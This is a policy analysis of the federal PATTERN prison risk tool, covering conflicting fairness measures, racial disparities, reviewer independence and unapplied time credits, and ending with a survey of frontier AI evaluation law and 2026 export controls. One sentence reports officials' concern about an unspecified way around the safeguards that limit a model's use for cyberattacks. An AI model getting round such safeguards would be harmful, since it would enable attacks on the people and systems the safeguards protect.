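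In Model 4, the odds ratio mostly showed no clear change between low and high scores. But a constant odds ratio produces the largest gap in reoffending rates in the middle of the scale. At a score where half of white men reoffend, their odds of reoffending are 1 and Black men's are 0.71, which means about 42 percent of Black men reoffend. This 8-point gap is larger than the average of 6.6 points, and the score is close to the line between low and medium risk. The National Institute of Justice found the same pattern among women released in 2014 and 2015. The gap averaged about 6 points for both Black and Hispanic women but was about 10 points at the proposed cut point.

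### Why the measures of fairness conflict

A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, made other measures of fairness widely known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct, and that the first followed from the second because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

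The table lists the four measures that Chouldechova defines, with the results for PATTERN's general scale among men released in 2019.

| Measure | What must be equal | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Reoffending at the same score | 6.6 points lower | Benchmark |
| Predictive parity | Share of the higher group who reoffend | 66% | 72% |
| Error rate balance | False positive rate | 41% | 19% |
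| | False negative rate | 23% | 37% |
| Statistical parity | Share of people in the higher group | 59% | 38% |

The conflict follows from simple counting. Take a group of N people.

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people in the higher risk group who reoffend.
- FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates: the shares of reoffenders in the lower risk group and of non-reoffenders in the higher one.

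There are N × p reoffenders, and N × p × (1 − FNR) of them are in the higher group. For every reoffender in that group there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds for any tool that sorts people into two groups, however its designers built it. For men released in 2019, the general scale gives:

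| | p | PPV | FNR | Calculation | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.225 | 1.000 × 0.524 × 0.775 | 0.406 |
| White men | 0.432 | 0.716 | 0.370 | 0.761 × 0.397 × 0.630 | 0.190 |

Suppose NIJ equalised two of these measures, with a PPV of 0.70 and a false negative rate of 30 percent for both groups. The false positive rate would still be 30 percent for Black men and 23 percent for white men, because their base rates (p) differ. NIJ could remove that difference by letting the false negative rate for Black men rise to 47 percent, but then the false negative rates would be unequal. As long as the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the three measures has to differ between the groups.

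NIJ correctly pointed out in both reviews that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness, but this explains only part of PATTERN's disparity. Black men's false positive rate was 2.14 times white men's. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.32 from the difference in base rates, 1.32 from Black men's lower positive predictive value (PPV), and 1.23 from their lower false negative rate. A different tool or cut point could change the last two. COMPAS was roughly calibrated between Black and white defendants, so its defenders could say that it passed one test and failed another. On the general scale, PATTERN fails all four tests for Black and white men.

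The equation also takes the base rate, p, as given, although part of the difference in p between groups may reflect policing. NIJ acknowledged in 2024 that it is often difficult or impossible to distinguish real group differences from bias in the records.

The men's violence scale produces the most awkward result. Black men were arrested for violence more often than white men with the same score, which suggests that the scale understates their risk. But among men who were not arrested for violence, 47 percent of Black men were in the higher-risk group, compared with 29 percent of white men, which suggests that it overstates their risk. Native American men showed no clear difference in arrests from white men with the same score, but 67 percent of those not arrested for violence were in the higher-risk group.

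Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates become unequal penalties. If everyone classified as higher risk gets one penalty and everyone else gets a lighter one, non-reoffenders in the racial group with the higher false positive rate get a larger penalty on average. The gap equals the difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Under the First Step Act, being rated low instead of medium risk for a year can be worth up to 180 days of usable credit. Multiplying that by the 21.6-percentage-point difference in false positive rates gives an average gap of about 39 days of credit for every 360 days in earning status. The real figure would be lower, because many men are ineligible for credits and BOP has often failed to apply them. The calculation also leaves out the violence scale.

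### Why the remedies stalled

The Department's first remedy was to drop age at first conviction and voluntary surrender from version 1.2. When the consultants tested that version on people released in 2014–15, they found much the same differential prediction as in version 1.3. The National Institute of Justice therefore warned that adopting version 1.3 would neither solve the problem nor make it worse.

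The consultants also tried reweighting, which meant finding the item whose link with reoffending differed most between racial groups, adjusting its points, and repeating this with the remaining items. This reduced the bias in some comparisons, but they concluded that reweighting would not work with several groups whose errors run in opposite directions. Most earlier studies of criminal risk tools had compared only Black and white people, while BOP's records use five groups.

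The criminal history item shows why racial neutrality was hard to achieve. NIJ acknowledges concerns that this item reflects bias. Halving its points would have lowered the average score by 11.5 for Black men released in 2019, 8.2 for white men, 6.9 for Hispanic men and 5.3 for Asian men. By a rough estimate, that would have closed about half of the six-point gap between Black and white men. But Hispanic and Asian men's scores, already too high relative to white men's, would have become even higher relative to them. Native American men's scores would have barely changed relative to white men's, so they would still have been too low. The change would also probably have made the tool less accurate.

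Correcting only the general scale would have a limited effect. About 56 percent of Black men released in 2019 were at medium or high risk on the violence scale, which would keep them in the higher risk group however far their general scores fell. If NIJ corrected the violence scale by the same standard, Black men's scores on it would go up.

Separate scales for each racial group would correct errors that run in opposite directions for different groups, and NIJ also expected them to be more accurate. A simpler version would add or subtract a fixed number of points for each group. For men released in 2019, equalising the general scale would mean subtracting about 6 points for Black men, 4 for Hispanic men and 8 for Asian men, and adding about 12 for Native American men. In 2021, the consultants calculated similar corrections for people released earlier but did not recommend using them.

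The main obstacle is equal protection law, the constitutional limit on how the government may treat people differently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, explain that courts apply "strict scrutiny" to any racial classification, including one by the federal government. The government must show that the classification serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Courts apply a less demanding standard to distinctions by sex, which helps explain why PATTERN can have separate scales for men and women. Nguyen and colleagues found a consensus that risk tools should not use race as an input, but disagreement about sex and age.

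NIJ quoted legal scholars who consider race-based scoring difficult to defend but "not impossible". Even if a court allowed it, it would face a serious objection. A Native American man with 30 points is rated low risk, and adding 12 points would move him to medium risk because of his ethnicity alone. He could lose the right to use his credits because other Native American men had reoffended more often than their scores predicted.

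Other remedies are less direct. The new cut points of 2022 did not change the racial differences among people with the same score. Refitting the weights to data on people released more recently might help Black men, whose gap has grown over time, but seems less likely to help Black women, whose gap has existed since the tool was introduced. Predicting reconvictions instead of arrests might also help.

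Researchers have also developed statistical methods for removing bias from predictions. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice expected that these methods could reduce differential prediction and possibly eliminate it, but only by giving up some accuracy or using race. Two years later it added a statistician, Greg Ridgeway of the University of Pennsylvania, to the review team. In August 2024 it called the disparity its "leading concern" and was still looking for a solution.

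### The case against the tool and the reply to it

Civil rights groups distrusted the process from the start. In its April 2019 *Statement for the Record* to the Justice Department, The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Justice Roundtable in questioning whether half the members of the Independent Review Committee met the legal requirements.

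NIJ's later results strengthened the ACLU's case for suspending PATTERN over its racial disparities. Among men who stayed out of trouble for three years, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have been in the higher risk group. The case does not depend on this gap in false positive rates being the right measure, because PATTERN also fails the test that NIJ chose. The federal defenders had complained that the tool was unvalidated, and validators have since repeatedly found differential prediction in the tool BOP now uses.

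NIJ argues that differential prediction does not by itself invalidate a tool. It borrowed its method from professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a difference between groups is a reason to investigate. With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. NIJ also notes that other criminal risk tools remain in use despite some differential prediction. These are good reasons not to discard a tool over a gap of one point, but they are weaker when the gap is six points and has persisted through several reviews.

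The law professor Melissa Hamilton gives a better reply, which is that the alternative may be worse. Staff who judged each prisoner without a score could easily be less accurate and more biased, and their bias would be harder to detect. This is plausible, but the August 2024 review does not compare PATTERN with unaided judgement. BOP could get some evidence from wardens' decisions on petitions from medium- and high-risk prisoners, although the wardens know each petitioner's risk level.

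Even if PATTERN beats instinct, that only justifies using some tool. It does not justify leaving a known error in this one.

### Leaving the choice to the analyst

Congress did not choose a measure of racial neutrality, so the Department and its consultants did. NIJ gave priority to differential prediction, which it described as the current emphasis in the field. This choice was sensible and probably the closest to the statute's wording. But when the Department defended the new cut points in April 2022, it cited the shares of Black and white men in the lower risk group, and comparing those shares is a test of statistical parity.

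Between the 2014–15 and 2019 releases, the difference between the shares of Black and white men in the lower group narrowed, while the gap at the same score grew. Depending on which measure they cited, an Attorney General could truthfully report that racial disparities had shrunk, and a critic could report that they had grown.

Some states have written more specific rules. Nguyen and colleagues describe a California law on pretrial tools that requires information on risk levels and accuracy by race, sex and type of offence, on risk levels by postcode, and on any disparate effect by income. This gives officials less freedom to report only a favourable comparison, although "accuracy" can still mean several things. Illinois requires its tool not to discriminate by race, among other things, but like Congress, it does not specify a measure.

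Congress could have required a comparison of reoffending rates across racial groups at the same score, limited how far those rates could differ, and said whether accuracy or equal error rates should take priority when they conflict. Lawmakers would then have had to decide openly which errors to accept. Without such a rule, a later Attorney General could prioritize a different measure even if the law stayed the same.

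## Who reviewed the tool and what their reviews left out

Congress set no minimum accuracy and no measure of racial disparity for PATTERN, so a lot depends on who reviews it. Five kinds of reviewers have examined the tool or the system around it since 2019.

| Reviewer | Who chose it | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Review Committee | A nonprofit host selected by NIJ | BOP staff, prisons and information | Advice to the Attorney General, for two years |
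| NIJ's consultants | NIJ | The developers' data and code, BOP records | Advice to the Department |
| GAO | Congress, through the Act | Individual BOP records, staff, prisons | Public recommendations |
| Justice Department's Inspector General | An office inside the Department with its own legal authority | Department records and staff | Public recommendations |
| Scholars, advocates and reporters | Themselves | Published reports | Publicity |

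None of them could order BOP to stop using a faulty version.

### The Independent Review Committee

Section 107 of the Act, which CustomsMobile reprints, gave the committee a strong position on paper. NIJ had to choose a nonpartisan, nonprofit host organization with expertise in risk tools, and the host had to appoint the members. The committee was to help with "reviewing and validating" the system, and BOP had to respond promptly when the committee asked for information or access to staff.

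The First Step Act required the committee to exist by 20 January 2019, but the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) did not announce the committee's host, a think tank called the Hudson Institute, until 8 April. The tool was due little more than three months later. According to *NIJ's Role Under the First Step Act* (2021), the committee started late because Congress had not funded the Act, and its appropriations subcommittees approved a transfer of other funds only on 2 April. NIJ then chose Hudson without a competition because it had no time for one.

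The Justice Roundtable (2019) objected to the delay and to the choice of host. Nadler and Bass, the Democrats who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and its crime subcommittee, remained concerned about the choice after the Department briefed congressional staff.

Walters (2019) described the committee's members and work to Congress in *Testimony Submitted by John P. Walters*. Four members had studied or worked in corrections. The fifth was a lawyer and former acting Attorney General. The sixth was Walters, a former head of national drug policy. He was also the chief operating officer of Hudson, the host, which had appointed him.

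The members held weekly calls, consulted nearly 85 organisations and individuals, and reported to the Attorney General on PATTERN, including "major concerns". They also asked for more statistical tests. Two of the tool's developers spent almost 200 hours on these, partly to look for errors and bias. But the coding errors remained in version 1.2, which the Department released three months after this testimony. The developers were testing their own work, and running the same data through the same code again would not have revealed a miscounted course.

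The committee gave its advice to the Department, so the public could not easily tell which concerns the Attorney General had accepted. The law required one report to Congress on the prisoners whose offences bar them from credits, but none on the tool's accuracy.

The committee's two-year term under the U.S. Code ended in July 2021 if counted from PATTERN's first release, five months before NIJ presented version 1.3. If counted from the January 2020 revision, the term still ended before the Attorney General adopted version 1.3. The only outside body with a legal duty to help validate PATTERN was therefore gone before BOP used correct weights.

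### Consultants who checked, rebuilt and validated

NIJ advertised for reviewers and in August 2020 hired two academics, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque. A statistician, Robert Morris, joined them in the spring of 2021. They found the errors because they had full access to the developers' files.

The reviewers were independent of the original developers, which mattered most at that stage because they had no reason to protect version 1.2. But they were never independent of the Justice Department, which paid them and owns the tool. They also stopped being independent of the tool when they rebuilt it as version 1.3. The National Institute of Justice published how they built and validated that version in a single report in December 2021.

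Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) call their journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, "the first external validation of PATTERN". Two of the three authors are the NIJ consultants. Statisticians often use "external validation" to mean a test on people whose records were not used to build the model, and the phrase may be accurate in that sense. Most other readers would take it to mean that outsiders did the testing.

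The consultants were validating their own work, but there is little sign that they tried to make it look good. In December 2021 they reported statistically significant racial differences in 28 of 48 tests. While the gap for Black men was still small, they warned that it seemed to be growing, and they kept reporting it in later reviews. Their tables were detailed enough for outsiders to calculate error rates that the Department had left out.

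The more serious risk is that the consultants share blind spots with one another, as the original developers did. They caught the developers' mistakes because they were new to the code. Only BOP's researchers seem to have checked version 1.3 in the same way, and they helped to build it. NIJ could fix this fairly cheaply by hiring a second team to compare the current code with the written definitions.

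The December 2021 report also wrongly states that people in the higher risk group cannot receive time credits. This basic mistake about the score's effects doesn't change the statistics, but it suggests that the validators were paying more attention to the forecast than to its consequences.

### The Inspector General and the first GAO report

The Inspector General looked at how BOP was carrying out the Act. Horowitz (2021), in *Impact of the Failure to Conduct Formal Policy Negotiations*, told BOP's director that the Act's policies were being held up because BOP and the staff union had held no formal policy negotiations for 20 months. As a result, BOP had not applied earned credits for about 60,000 people, according to Good Morning America's *DOJ finds Bureau of Prisons failed to apply earned time credits*. BOP said it had to negotiate the change with the union first.

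This failure was different in kind from those the consultants had found. For almost three years after the Act passed, a prisoner could have a correct score and enough credits and still get nothing for them. But the Inspector General's memorandum covered labour relations and policy, not PATTERN's accuracy.

GAO works for Congress, which makes it the reviewer most clearly independent of the Department and BOP. The Act requires it to keep assessing how both carry out the law. In March 2023 GAO reported that BOP lacked the data to tell whether staff were assessing prisoners on time. BOP also had no way to monitor whether it offered enough programmes. It had changed its method of calculating credits during 2022, and some people may have lost credits as a result.

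GAO made eight recommendations, and BOP rejected two. At least seven were still open when GAO updated its public tracker in January 2026. Several depend on software that would combine risk assessments, needs assessments and credits in one monthly calculation. BOP first expected to have the software in September 2023, then in September 2024. It paused the work in 2025 and now plans to resume after replacing its main prisoner database, which it expected to do in September 2026.

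GAO had the independence and access to run its own tests of PATTERN, but did not. For its January 2026 audit, it obtained individual records on 139,896 prisoners and used them to study deadlines, programmes and credits. It assessed accuracy and bias by reading NIJ's reports and interviewing officials and contractors, then concluded that the Department had validated the tool as required. The consultants' work is therefore the only statistical basis for both the Department's and GAO's statements about validity.

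### What outsiders could find

In the law review article *Reprogramming Recidivism*, Cyphert (2020) criticised the AUC as a weak proxy for accuracy before the consultants had published anything. She also asked how a prisoner can challenge a score, which validation does not address. Stimson (2020) defended the tool for the Heritage Foundation in *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, calling PATTERN neutral and the Department's approach prudent. BOP was using miscoded weights and misprinted points at the time. Neither Cyphert nor Stimson could have found the coding errors from the published reports.

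Reporters brought the problems to a much wider audience. WUNC noted that the Department had released the December 2021 review, which contained evidence of uneven results by race, days before Christmas. When the Department announced the new version the following April, Michigan Public (2022) quoted the law professor Melissa Hamilton, who thought disparities were almost inevitable in a tool that counts criminal history, prison discipline and education. She thought the Department would have to correct for bias in policing, prosecution and prisons, which would take much more than adjusting the weights.

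The National Institute of Justice heard from critics. Its *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022) reproduces statements from two sessions that September, including ones from federal defenders, the Brennan Center and Hamilton.

A points table lets outsiders work out which risk levels a person can reach. Gerchick and Buskey (2022), in *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, found from PATTERN's table that a man under 26 apparently cannot reach minimum risk, however many programmes he completes. Version 1.3 gives him 35 points for age on the general scale, and he can take off at most 22. His lowest possible score is therefore 13, but the minimum level ends at 5.

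The problem is wider than they reported. A man aged 26 to 29 gets 28 points for age, so his lowest possible score is 6, one point too high for the minimum level. No man under 30 can be at minimum risk. The consultants first proposed a minimum level that ended at 11, which men aged 26 to 29 could have reached. Minimum and low risk carry the same rights to credits, so this does not keep anyone in prison longer under the Act. But young men at low risk have no lower level to reach, although Congress promised prisoners at every level a real chance to reduce their classification.

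Outsiders can check little more than this without individual records, which seem to be available only to people with official backing. The consultants got them through a contract, and GAO got them through its legal authority. In 2024 an analyst for the Council on Criminal Justice still had to work from published totals. No unaffiliated researcher appears to have repeated the validation on individual records, though that doesn't prove BOP would refuse every request.

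The Department has withheld the data because of its agreements with the states, but those agreements cover only the arrest records. BOP could in principle release anonymised item values and scores without the arrest records. Outsiders could then check whether BOP adds up the points correctly, but not whether the scores predict reoffending.

### Credits that BOP did not apply

The yearly validation studies measure whether people with higher scores reoffend more often. They do not track whether people who earn credits and reach a low enough risk level leave prison earlier, as they are supposed to under the Act.

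GAO's January 2026 audit started with people who were in a BOP prison on 30 March 2024 and were eligible to use credits. They had been at minimum or low risk in their last two assessments, or had won a petition to the warden. GAO used each person's projected release date and credits to calculate the earliest date they could have moved to a halfway house or home confinement. For 29,934 people, that date allowed a move by the end of the year, and GAO compared it with what BOP had done.

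| Result by 31 December 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moved, with all credits applied | 8,744 | 29% |
| Moved, with only some credits applied | 5,107 | 17% |
| Still in prison | 16,083 | 54% |

The last two rows add up to the 21,190 people for whom BOP did not apply all the credits. BOP did far better with supervised release, where GAO found that it had applied all the credits for 98 percent of 12,637 people.

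The count of 21,190 cases does not distinguish people who moved a week late from people who never moved, and GAO did not publish how many days they lost. Some had detainers, which are requests from another authority to take custody of a prisoner, but BOP could not say how many. BOP Reform, a website critical of BOP, accepts that not all of the cases are BOP errors.

BOP also had a partial explanation. Until October 2024, staff began arranging a move 17 to 19 months before a projected release date that left out credits the person had yet to earn, so they often started too late. BOP then introduced a planning date that includes future credits, but most of GAO's study period had already passed.

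Its explanation about space is less convincing. Staff at all four prisons that GAO visited mainly blamed a shortage of halfway house beds, but the BOP branch that manages halfway houses told GAO there was no significant national backlog. In February 2026, GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026) repeated the 21,190 figure and added that BOP did not know how many people in prison could already have moved and had not fully assessed how much space it needed. BOP had also paid halfway houses late about 70 percent of the time in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and one halfway house representative said this made some operators reluctant to bid for new contracts.

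BOP agreed with all seven recommendations in that report. According to NOTUS's *Bureau of Prisons Wastes Millions Holding Inmates It Could Transfer*, BOP also said that it now consistently moves people in line with the credits they have earned. That would be a major improvement, but BOP had told GAO that it had no readily available record of when people become eligible, so it is hard to see how BOP could know whether it does this.

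For people at medium or high risk, the problem was getting the warden to approve a petition. BOP's own policy requires, among other things, three years without a disciplinary offence. GAO found that from February 2023 to February 2025, BOP received 304 petitions and approved 36, all from people at medium risk. About 25,000 people at medium or high risk were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024. Petitions could have corrected some of PATTERN's false positives, but BOP approved too few to correct many.

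GAO found other gaps between the score and the law's aims. By September 2025 BOP had finished evaluating only two of its 48 programmes to reduce reoffending. The first validation of SPARC-13, the needs assessment, found that some of its parts did not measure the needs they were supposed to. The Act requires staff to show twice a year that they can use the system competently, but BOP had no process for this. One employee told GAO they did not know what went into a prisoner's risk score.

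The Bureau of Prisons has since assigned more staff to work on credits. In August 2025 it had a team calculating home confinement dates by hand (Bureau of Prisons, 2025). The team started with people already in halfway houses, to free up beds, and planned to move on to people in prison as places opened.

On 24 September 2026, the Bureau of Prisons (BOP) announced a First Step Act Office that reports directly to the bureau's director. The office will oversee credits and compliance, write guidance, manage the Act's budget and evaluate programmes. A single office with the director's attention could well fix some of the confusion that GAO described, but it cannot replace an outside reviewer because it will monitor work that it also manages. BOP did not say how many staff the office would have or by what date everyone would get their full credits.

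### Reoffending among people released under the Act

The law also promised to reduce reoffending. Bhati (2024) made the best-known estimate of its effect on reoffending in *First Step Act*, written for the Council on Criminal Justice. BOP had reported that 9.7 percent of the 44,673 people released under the Act between 2020 and January 2024 had been rearrested or returned to custody. Among everyone who left federal prison in 2019, the figure was 44.8 percent.

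Those two numbers are not comparable. People released under the Act were mostly lower risk, and many had been out for only a short time, while BOP had followed the 2019 group for three years. Bhati therefore estimated that 21.5 percent of the people released in 2019 would have reoffended if they had had the same mix of PATTERN risk levels and the same time since release as those released under the Act. Differences in risk level and follow-up time account for about two-thirds of the original 35-point gap. The Council's headline that reoffending was 55 percent lower comes from the remaining difference, between 21.5 and 9.7 percent.

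The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which Bhati acknowledges. He had only published totals, so he had to make assumptions about individuals. The pandemic disrupted policing and courts differently for the two groups. Even among people at the same risk level, those who earned early release had probably behaved better or been more motivated. Only about 54 percent had completed even one programme to reduce reoffending, so he thought it unlikely that the programmes had caused such a large drop.

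A change to PATTERN may also have skewed Bhati's comparison. Bhati sorted the 2019 group with the current tool, which has a higher score limit for low-risk men than the version BOP used until May 2022. If BOP recorded the risk levels of people released before then under the old limit, its "low-risk" men had lower scores than the men Bhati compared them with, which would make the Act look somewhat more successful than it was.

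The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of time credits. Bhati found lower reoffending at all four risk levels, but people at medium and high risk could rarely use credits, so most of them probably left under other parts of the Act. His figures are fairly good evidence that early releases did not cause a surge in reoffending, but weak evidence that the Act reduced it, and he says they are not an evaluation of the law.

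A proper evaluation would follow individuals and record how each person left prison, which programmes they completed and what they were later arrested for. The Department has most of these records. It told Congress that a fair test should follow people released in fiscal year 2023 for three years, so results could come in 2026 at the earliest. But GAO thinks the Department is unlikely to prioritise these results now that its duty to report them to Congress has expired.

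## What frontier AI evaluation rules require

The First Step Act let the Attorney General decide what PATTERN measures and where its risk levels begin, but it required one tool for every federal prisoner and a public review each year. The main laws on frontier AI models require companies to test their own models but mostly let them choose the tests.

These laws use two kinds of threshold. A coverage threshold determines which models a law applies to, usually by how much computation was used to train them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, at which a rule or company policy requires stronger safeguards. PATTERN has no coverage threshold, because BOP scores everyone in its custody. PATTERN's cut points are closer to capability thresholds. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York wrote coverage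 thresholds into law but let companies set the capability thresholds.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 51*, as posted by the European Commission, applies this label to models with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would pass that threshold in about 12 days.

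A provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, the European Commission's guidelines let the provider base its argument on the model's capabilities. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not substantiated. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its published answers on the Act list capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria.

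Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, and is much quicker to adopt than a new law. In July 2026 the EU amended other parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), but the figure in Article 51 was still 10²⁵ at the end of that month.

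Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act does not name a test or set a passing score.

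The public learns little from these evaluations. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers record the results in technical documents, which they give to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, on request. Confidentiality rules protect these documents, and Article 53 makes only a summary of the training data public. It also lets the Commission specify measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", but mainly for computation and energy use, so this power is a doubtful basis for standardising tests of dangerous capabilities.

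The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

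The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission (2025) published its Safety and Security chapter in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to convince the Commission another way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

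The chapter requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each, the company defines risk tiers, largely in terms of what a model can do, and decides which tiers are unacceptable. It then tests the model, judges whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office. The tests can include sets of questions, simulated tasks, adversarial testing, and experiments that compare people working with and without the model. The methods must be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

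METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template with sample risk tiers. In the template, the risk of cyberattacks becomes unacceptable when a model can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this wording and that companies can change it. Two companies could therefore sign the same Code and test for the same ability, but set different thresholds for unacceptable risk.

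Signatories must reassess their overall framework at least once a year. For their most capable models, they normally have to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. That is more often than the law requires for PATTERN. Companies can report this often because they can test a model in weeks, whereas NIJ's consultants have to wait three years to see who reoffends. But signatories only have to publish summaries of these documents, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

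### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to hold developers to account.

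California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need almost four months to perform that many. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to evaluate it under the EU rules but would have no duties for that model under California's law.

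Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must update the framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025). When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the official digest on CalMatters.

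California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This makes published commitments enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to little. A developer can loosen a capability threshold if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The coverage threshold is harder to change because only the legislature can change it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

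New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition. The amendments also added the $500 million revenue threshold and lowered penalties, as predicted in National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

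The two states differ most in who runs the system. New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could later make the duties more specific without new legislation.

Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The order alone cannot override a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

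### The federal framework and the June export controls

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so federal practice rests on presidential orders and older statutes. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

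The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

On 4 August, White House staff went over the finished framework with selected companies. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies can submit closed models, whose inner workings they do not release. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune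 (2026), objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

By then the government had already restricted two models without using the framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newly released Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

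The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for cyberattacks. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

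Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion normally means that a product reaches people who should not have it. Anthropic's models had in effect gone from acceptable to unacceptable and back in under three weeks, and outsiders could not check either decision against a published standard.

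### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who can read the framework, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner made the full argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

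The argument depends on the sequence of events. The government took Anthropic's models off the market ten days after disclaiming any licensing power. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did, because any developer now knows what could happen if it refuses a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, also spoke to Semafor of a "de facto licensing regime".

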